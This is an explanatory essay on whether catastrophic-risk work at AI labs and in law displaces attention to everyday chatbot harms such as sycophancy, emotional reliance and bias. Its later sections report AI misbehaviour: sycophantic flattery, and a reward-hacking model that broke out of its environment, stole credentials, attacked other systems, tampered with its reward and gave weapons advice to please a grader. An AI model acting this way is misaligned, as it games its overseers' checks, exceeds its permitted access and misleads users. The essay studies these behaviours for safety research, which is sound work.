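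Reuel and colleagues left out biosecurity tests and had no category for mental health or sycophancy. Chalkidis and Søgaard covered both weapons and mental health. They searched documents on seven developers' models from 2022 to 2025 for keywords and checked the matches by hand. They found that developers had considered discrimination from the start and paid more attention to hacking and weapons over the last two years, but gave little attention to mental health. Their standard was very loose, though, because they counted a developer as considering a risk if it discussed the risk, tested for it or merely intended to reduce it.

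Their OpenAI documents also stop with the first GPT-5 system card, from August 2025. In October OpenAI published its addendum on sensitive conversations, and in its GPT-5.1 addendum it confirmed that it had added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to the standard set it runs before release. A search ending a few months later would have given a different picture of the company.

### How many pages does each risk get?

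Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, in September 2026. Its table of contents allows a rough count of the pages on each subject. Each section's length here is the next section's starting page number minus its own, and the whole section counts toward the subject in its heading.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
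| Hacking | 14 |
| Autonomy, mainly the ability to speed up AI research | 9 |
| Mental health: suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | 4 |
| Sycophancy | No section of its own |
| Harassment | No section of its own |

That makes 39 pages on catastrophic risks and four on the everyday harms in the table, a ratio of about ten to one. Anthropic's chapter on safeguards also has two pages on child safety, seven on bias, politics and elections, and five on harmful requests, which may include harassment. If everyday harm is defined broadly enough to include the whole chapter, its total rises to 18 pages and the ratio falls to about two to one.

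The 49-page alignment assessment is harder to classify. Counting it as catastrophic-risk work would bring that total to 88 pages. But Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covered sycophancy in its alignment assessment, and the newer assessment has sections on misleading users and on the model's character. A count based on headings will therefore miss some work on everyday harm.

Anthropic also gives 27 pages to model welfare (whether the model itself has experiences or interests that matter), more than it gives to chemical and biological weapons. If subjects competed for pages, model welfare would take more space from users' mental health than weapons testing would.

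OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra begins with seven points that the company considers the most important about the safety of the launch. Four are mainly about hacking, misalignment or the monitoring of misalignment. Two are mainly about whether the model resists manipulation and avoids damaging actions while using a computer. One is mainly about safer answers to risky requests, including requests from users under 18. None mentions sycophancy, emotional reliance or harassment.

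The same card has more on everyday harm than this opening suggests. OpenAI ran six tests on how the model treats teenagers, and three of them covered self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. The seven opening points include the improved protections for teenagers, but not the testing for emotional reliance.

### Why are papers and pages a poor measure of effort?

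Much of the work on everyday harm never becomes a paper. For example, a team can help users by changing a chatbot's instructions so that it stops praising reckless plans, without publishing anything about the change. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although labs rely on both to protect users. The researchers also excluded system cards, where labs now report many of their tests.

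Labs may also choose not to publish. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A company may therefore publish fewer papers on a subject because it has become more secretive, not because it has stopped working on it.

Labs disclose some of the work they don't publish as papers in other forms. Anthropic described its efforts on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy in a post on its website, which a survey of conference papers would miss. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported measurements of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in live use, which can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing. OpenAI's pre-release tests concentrate on near-worst cases, often very long conversations that already contain bad replies from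 older models.

A short test can also be strict. OpenAI built its October 2025 tests for emotional reliance and mental health around conversations in which its models were not yet giving ideal answers. A hundred difficult conversations could reveal more about a model than ten pages of charts from a test every model passes.

Weapons sections may be long because their conclusions are difficult to defend. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Because Anthropic admitted some uncertainty about this judgment, it had to present several kinds of evidence and explain how it weighed them. Mental-health results can fit in a small table, as they do in OpenAI's card for Astra.

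Page counts also don't show what a lab does with a bad result. Adding ten more pages on suicide and self-harm to the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would not have given anyone at Anthropic the power to stop the models' release.

### Has attention to everyday harms fallen?

A decline in attention to everyday harms as work on advanced AI grew would be better evidence of crowding out than a small share in a single year. In Silva, which has the longest series, safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 between 2020 and 2025. Safety overtook ethics, but ethics papers also rose from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers at the conferences.

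A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many conference places ethics could have lost to safety. If the number of places in 2025 was fixed and safety had kept its 2020 share of 0.5%, about 1,180 of safety's places would have gone to other papers. Ethics would have gained about 76 of them, or 6% more than it had, if it had received them in proportion to its share of those other papers. The loss would be larger if many of the new safety researchers would otherwise have worked on ethics, and close to zero if they would otherwise have worked on making models faster.

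Silva reports that at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers while safety reached 6.4%. This is a better sign of displacement, because researchers from both fields were submitting to the same places. But the number of ethics papers still grew, and the 836 at these conferences in 2025 were more than twice as many as all ten conferences accepted in 2020. About two-thirds of Silva's ethics papers are on fairness, discrimination, privacy or surveillance, so the trend is weak evidence about research on chatbots and distressed users.

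The labs' own reporting on bias declined. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported detailed bias results for its early models, including Llama 2, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest one. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. Across all developers, the average score for bias reporting fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Each average depends on which companies released models that quarter, so comparisons within a company are more reliable.

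Part of this decline coincided with the growth of catastrophic-risk testing, as we would expect if that testing crowded out other evaluations. But Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models, who gave different reasons. One said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, it was "something we downplay". The same person said that developers often run such evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another interviewee thought that companies had stopped reporting environmental impacts because they didn't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to settle the matter, but these people had direct knowledge of how developers make such decisions.

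Strauss and colleagues found that companies now publish less on bias and more on alignment. This finding comes closest to showing one kind of work replacing the other, but some of the change may only be in how papers are labeled. They note that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with in training before release. A paper that takes this approach could easily count as alignment, even if it covers the same subject as an older paper on bias.

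Mental health was different because the labs paid it so little attention at first that catastrophic-risk work had almost nothing to displace. OpenAI published its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance six months after it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and two months after Adam Raine's parents sued. Public pressure explains that timing better than any change in OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk.

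## Do warnings of catastrophe distract the public and lawmakers from present harms?

Public pressure seems to have pushed OpenAI into testing for mental health and emotional reliance. If warnings about extinction weaken that pressure, they could reduce everyday harm mitigation even at a lab that never moves staff between the two kinds of safety work. This effect is easier to check than a lab's budget, because laws, grants and survey results are mostly public.

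### How a warning could distract

The distraction claim is about cause and effect. Warnings of catastrophe take up news coverage, hearings and grants that would otherwise have gone to harms such as discrimination or delusions reinforced by chatbots. Voters and lawmakers then demand less action on those harms, so companies do less about them. In 2023 the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested a mechanism in the magazine Noema. Attention is finite, and people take cues from each other about what deserves it, so a few famous voices can shift a whole debate. (Their own worry was that extinction would distract from problems outside AI, such as climate change.)

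In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument as critics usually make it in the press. Critics claim that talk of extinction has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate control over how the public discusses risk, and bills aimed at future systems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

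They particularly doubt that warnings of extinction caused the rise in investment or gave technology executives their influence. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the executives had plenty of influence before they began to warn about extinction. Lawmakers did not ignore present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm.

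Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want a lab to clean its training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think this does nothing to reduce that risk. Co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party, but readers can check its main evidence for themselves.

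### What do frightening headlines do to people's other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first step, whether warnings affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

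Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five news items on existential threats from AI, another group five on its present harms, and a third five on its benefits. A control group saw none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing several possible outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats. The last column is the probability of an effect at least this large occurring by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

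| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
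| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Of the seven results for present harms, six are increases and one is a decrease. Only one of the increases, in Study 1, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

The decrease in Study 2 deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Study 3 did not find the same decrease, and its estimate is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of about 0.16 points, which could be chance. A small distraction effect is therefore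 possible, though a large one is unlikely.

Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

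### What the experiments leave open

Participants could give every risk a high rating, but an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. The experiments also added headlines about extinction to a survey, so they didn't test whether such headlines replace others, as the distraction claim holds. And participants read the headlines only once, while people who followed the news in 2023 saw similar warnings for months.

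The experiments also don't show how a lab would spend its budget. An executive could be just as worried about suicidal users after reading about extinction and still assign the next ten hires to testing models for weapons risks. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

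Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, had already described a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the hypothetical dangers that dominate some influential international initiatives. They blame private interests and geopolitics as well as speculation about extinction. The experiments don't contradict their argument, because it concerns institutions, and a government can set a narrow agenda whatever the public thinks. But the gap doesn't prove that the initiatives displaced attention to documented harms, which might have received no more attention without them.

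Another critic who changed his mind is Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. He praised the experiments and said he had been wrong about distraction, a conclusion he had reached more than a year earlier. He extended that view to politics, where he thinks the ethics and safety camps have repeatedly benefited from each other's lobbying since 2023, even though they rarely want to work together.

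### Attention and money after the 2023 warnings

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. In late 2023 he examined whether that spring's warnings had drawn attention or money away from present harms. He looked at new policies, Google searches, ethics researchers' Twitter followings, and grants, and made a comparison with environmentalism.

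The policy evidence mostly suggested that warnings of catastrophe had not distracted lawmakers from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Grunewald found this reasonable, because an international summit suits dangers that no country can contain alone.

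For searches, he used data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics and people, allowing for interest in AI generally. He measured changes in standard deviations, which express how much a topic's searches normally vary. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation:

- searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1;
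- searches for Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", rose by 0.4, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3;
- the other ten showed no clear change.

Grunewald names only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, but the fall for "AI ethics" was also too large to be easily explained by chance. Searches for "AI ethics" were still higher after the warnings than before. His estimates also assume that nothing except interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic.

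Ethics researchers gained followers at least as fast in spring 2023 as before. This is weak evidence about attention to present harms, because a researcher can gain followers by attacking predictions of extinction without anyone reading more about wrongful arrests.

Grants are a more direct measure of what critics fear losing, and some have grown. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

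These grants make a collapse in funding very unlikely, but foundations can take months to decide, and some may have decided before the warnings. We also don't know what they would have given without the warnings. They might have promised $300 million instead of $200 million, or made no promise at all.

Grunewald's results fit the view that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. Someone who learns that a model could help make a weapon has no obvious reason to trust it more with a job application. The rise in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1 is consistent with this, though the weaker results in Study 3 make it uncertain. Political opposition can also set back efforts to address both concerns. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous models.

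### Two Californian laws in two weeks

California passed laws on both catastrophic AI risk and chatbots in 2025, which suggests that lawmakers can handle more than one kind of risk at a time. Governor Newsom signed *California SB 53* (2025), the law on catastrophic risk, on September 29 and *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the law on chatbots, on October 13. The same State Assembly committee had examined both bills, so they competed for some of the same legislators' time.

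| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of very large models, with most duties limited to companies earning over $500 million a year | Anyone offering a companion chatbot in California |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Maintain and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| Other duties | Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break; take steps against sexual content for minors |
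| Regular reports | Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Crisis referrals and protocols, every year from July 2027 |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by capabilities such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant like ChatGPT could therefore fall under the law, even if its maker does not sell it as a companion.

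SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary by the time they release a model. SB 243 does not require a similar assessment for suicide or self-harm before release, and it does not mention sycophancy or delusions.

Legislators also weakened SB 243 before passing it. The version the California State Assembly analysed in July would have required regular outside audits with published summaries, but the final law requires no audits. This does not look like crowding out, because SB 53 did not keep a similar requirement either and only makes developers describe how they use outside assessors.

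Penalties are not consistently heavier for catastrophic risk either. SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SB 243, the chatbot law, lets an injured person claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 50,000 users could each prove an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $50 million. Proving injury would be hard, but a company with a popular product could owe much more under SB 243 than under SB 53.

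The two campaigns had different supporters, though the catastrophic-risk bill appealed well beyond the AI safety community. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union and Tech Oversight California as supporters, alongside groups worried about AI going rogue. A child-psychiatry association backed SB 243.

### Mandatory and optional risks in Europe

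The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to ranking one kind of harm above the other. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, but they have much more freedom to decide which of these are large enough to count.

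In response to the code's mandatory list, OpenAI and xAI both built their 2026 frameworks around its four risks, and neither added emotional reliance. A lab that wants to do only what the code clearly requires can focus on those four, so the code may influence staffing even though it does not require less work on everyday harm.

But the EU kept legislating on everyday harm. Its ban on AI "nudification", which followed the Grok scandal, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. It applies to general image tools as well as specialised apps. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards,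 such as abuse detection, before they can offer a system in the EU.

The AI Act's maximum fine for letting users digitally undress strangers is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, such as assessing whether a model helps with weapons, is €15 million or 3%. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, these maximums would be €1.4 billion and €600 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but if concern about catastrophe had pushed everyday harm aside, we would expect the higher maximum to apply to catastrophic risks.

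### Britain drops bias

The best evidence that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms comes from Britain. In 2024, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. The committee's examples of these problems included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation and disinformation. It did not rule out catastrophe.

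In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is more direct evidence than any from AI labs, because a single public body with a single budget explicitly gave up one subject while keeping its work on catastrophic risks.

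But fear of catastrophe may not have been the reason for the change, which came days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation of AI. By then, "bias" and "safety" had both become awkward words in Washington. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which includes everyday harms such as fraud and AI-generated child abuse images. Britain had founded the institute largely because of worries about advanced AI, and without them it might have had no such body to study bias.

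The institute continued to study ordinary users' emotional reliance on AI, although its new name suggests that it wouldn't. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included a survey of more than 2,000 British adults. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, 8% did so every week, and 4% every day. The survey measured use, so it can't show how many people became unhealthily dependent. Researchers also studied an online forum for users of AI companions and found that, when the service broke down, people described symptoms resembling withdrawal, such as anxiety and restlessness.

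### Consumer protection covers both

Regulators can sometimes act on present harms without a new law. In December 2025, dozens of American attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for tests before release, independent audits, and a system for reporting psychological harm much as companies report security breaches. The letter creates no legal duty, but the attorneys general can sue.

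Eight of the states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so concern about chatbots and teenagers extends beyond the political left. OpenAI responded that it had strong protections for young users, including the teenage version of ChatGPT it introduced in August.

On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The subpoenas followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Those incidents dominated AI news that autumn,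 but the states still went ahead with their suits over delusions and suicide.

The FTC's investigation also shows that the same legal power can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. In September 2025 the agency used it to question seven companies about how their companion chatbots affect children. A year later it was asking about autonomous hacking. A company that calls its product safe may mislead customers whether the danger is a flattering chatbot or a model that breaks into computers. The agency has a limited number of investigators, so the hacking inquiry could slow its work on chatbots, but no evidence of that has emerged so far.

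### How the law changes what a lab must staff

A legal duty gives a safety team some protection when executives look for savings. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, so they need staff who can complete those assessments on time. They also need someone who can recognise a critical incident and report it within 15 days. SB 243 requires a suicide protocol, a yearly count of crisis referrals and "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Meeting these requirements takes clinical advice and data analysis, but perhaps only a handful of staff. The EU's ban creates work for people who build filters and detect abuse.

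Investigations need staff too. Lawyers can assemble many of the documents requested in a 50-page subpoena, but safety researchers have to explain what happened in an incident. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the company warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

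Laws that are each sensible could still crowd out work on one kind of harm if they impose stricter duties on another. Suppose a lab has 50 people working on catastrophic risk and 50 on everyday harm, and must cut 20 jobs. With no legal duties, it might cut ten from each team, leaving both with 40. If it needs all 50 people on catastrophic risk to meet its legal duties, all 20 cuts fall on the everyday harm team, which shrinks to 30. If the law also requires work on everyday harm that takes at least 40 people, the lab can cut only ten jobs from that team and must cut the other ten outside safety.

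SB 243 probably sets a much lower minimum than that. A lab could comply with a written protocol, a crisis-line message and a yearly count, and still have nobody testing whether its next model encourages delusions. Lawsuits may do more to protect the jobs of people who do such testing, because even a large mental-health team costs far less than a major settlement. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the eight states sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

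## Is sycophancy an early form of the misalignment that safety researchers fear?

Some safety researchers think that work on everyday harms also makes catastrophe less likely. In their view, a chatbot that praises a bad business plan and an advanced system that deceives its overseers have the same fault: training has taught both to earn a good score instead of doing what people wanted. Research on flattery would then be low-stakes practice for a dangerous problem, and a lab that had to cut 20 safety jobs would find it harder to justify taking them all from the everyday harm team. The evidence for this view is good for some catastrophic risks and poor for others.

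### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Developers usually train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores replies by how likely raters are to prefer them. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

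Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose a flattering wrong answer over a polite correction 60% of the time. In the usual statistical model, the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give formulas for what happens when training works perfectly. Applied to this example, they reduce to:

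odds of flattery after training = odds before training × 1.5^β

Here β is the strength of the push towards high scores.

| Chance of flattery before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

In the first row, light training reproduces the raters' preferences, but strong training exaggerates them. Four in ten raters wanted the correction, yet at β = 10 only about one user in 60 gets it. The last row shows that training has less flattery to amplify on subjects where the chatbot rarely flatters people to begin with. This mechanism fits OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, in which thumbs-up ratings gained influence over training.

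Training does not always make flattery more common when most raters prefer it, because strong dislikes count for more than mild preferences. Suppose raters prefer a flattering reply to each of nine possible corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth correction to the flattering reply 99% of the time. The average log-odds for flattery are then slightly negative, so gentle training makes it less common. Because one excellent correction can outweigh nine mediocre ones, raters need to see good corrections as well as polite ones.

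Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, where the corrections scored higher on average. Across all the questions, though, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

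Raters' preference for agreement also varies with who they are and what they are judging. In a study for Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between replies. In Anthropic's dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in a five-country dataset designed to capture diverse values. Much of this agreement was appropriate, since users are often right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in the five countries slightly preferred disagreement.

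Raters may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, a model learns to imitate examples of good replies. By the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training, on all three tests. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

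This weakens the link between flattery and catastrophic misalignment, because a model that flatters by imitating agreeable text has not learned to seek approval. However, larger models wrote many of the examples, and those models had been through preference training, so the tendency to agree could have come indirectly from raters. The three models are also much smaller than the leading labs' models, and none received anything like OpenAI's thumbs-up signal. Imitation and training for approval probably both contribute to sycophancy, in proportions that vary by model.

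### From "sycophants" to models that attack for a high score

The idea that sycophancy might be related to catastrophic risk predates ChatGPT. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares training a powerful model to hiring someone more capable than oneself. Three kinds of candidate could do well in the interview. A "saint" has exactly the goals the employer wants. A "sycophant" seeks short-term approval, even in ways that are bad in the long run. A "schemer" performs well to gain opportunities to pursue its own goals later.

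Cotra's sycophant might go well beyond flattery. If it ran a company whose owner liked good figures, it might falsify the accounts because it cared more about the owner's approval than the company's health. It wouldn't need to hate the owner or want power. With enough ability and authority, it could do enormous damage.

Researchers then began to measure the mild version. In Anthropic's 2022 evaluation, a fictional user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, so a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Yang and colleagues ran these questions on the finished versions of their three models, which scored between 92% and 94%.

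Anthropic's next study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found sycophancy in five AI assistants and examined whether human preferences contribute to it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described pairs of replies using 23 features and estimated how each feature affected which reply people preferred. Their statistical model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a far larger reward model. All else equal, people tended to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

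None of this showed that a flattering model would go on to do anything worse. In the 2024 experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, some models trained on mild gaming went on to tamper with their own reward, though rarely. This shows that small cheats can lead to serious ones, but not that this will happen in many models.

A much larger experiment produced far more alarming behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's real training tasks, all of which they knew it could cheat on. They thought the resulting model was roughly what an ordinary training run might produce if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

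The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and then went further. In simulated hacking tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

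Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. It therefore resembles Cotra's sycophant much more than her schemer, and shows that a model can be very dangerous without a long-term plan. It also passed most ordinary alignment tests, which worried the researchers because such a model could easily reach users.

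But Hacker-Opus learned from tasks with exploitable scoring, not from people who rewarded flattery. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding apparent success can lead to severe misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because a model could learn to agree with users without learning to look for flaws in a grader. Efforts to prevent attacks like these should start with repairing the training tasks. Anthropic has been doing this since its own models were involved in cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had failed to predict.

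### Do bad traits come together?

Small faults could also lead to large ones if teaching a model one bad habit changes its whole character. In 2025 researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since the same training makes a model behave badly on some questions and hardly affects others. A model's internal activity before the training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly, so the outcome depends on the model as well as on the bad examples.

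Another line of research from 2025 looks for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find one for sycophancy, researchers can record the activity when the model agrees with the user and when it disagrees, and average the difference over many questions. They can then add this direction to the model's activity and see whether the model flatters people more.

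Yang and colleagues did this with 450 questions. Strengthening the direction raised one model's sycophancy on new questions from 23 to about 50 on a 100-point scale, and another's from about 22 to 42. The third model's score rose only from 27 to 28. The method can therefore isolate a cause of flattery in some models, but it does not work equally well in all of them.

Sycophancy and malice have separate directions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines "evil" as actively seeking to make people suffer, and sycophancy as putting users' satisfaction first through praise and agreement. These definitions alone give no reason to expect a flattering model to become a cruel one. A lab can use the directions to test for a link by training a model to flatter less and checking whether the direction for malice also weakens. If the two move independently, work on flattery will do little to prevent emergent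 misalignment.

### How often does Claude flatter people?

Laboratory tests often use questions written to provoke sycophancy, so they can't measure how common it is in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer because it studied actual conversations. It sampled a million from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after limiting the sample to unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

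Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Relationship conversations were common enough to account for about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic worked on those first. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped to see it.

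Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back against its answer and 9% of those in which they didn't. People pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects. The 38% figure for spirituality may partly reflect how hard those conversations are to grade, since a grader can't check a claim about the divine against a fact and may mistake respect for someone's faith for excessive agreement. The grader was a version of Claude, and staff checked only a small number of its decisions by hand.

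Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, containing the kinds of pressure that had led Claude to give in, and trained newer models on them. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's constitution. To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had flattered the user and asked the new model to continue them as though it had written the earlier replies. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other kinds of guidance too.

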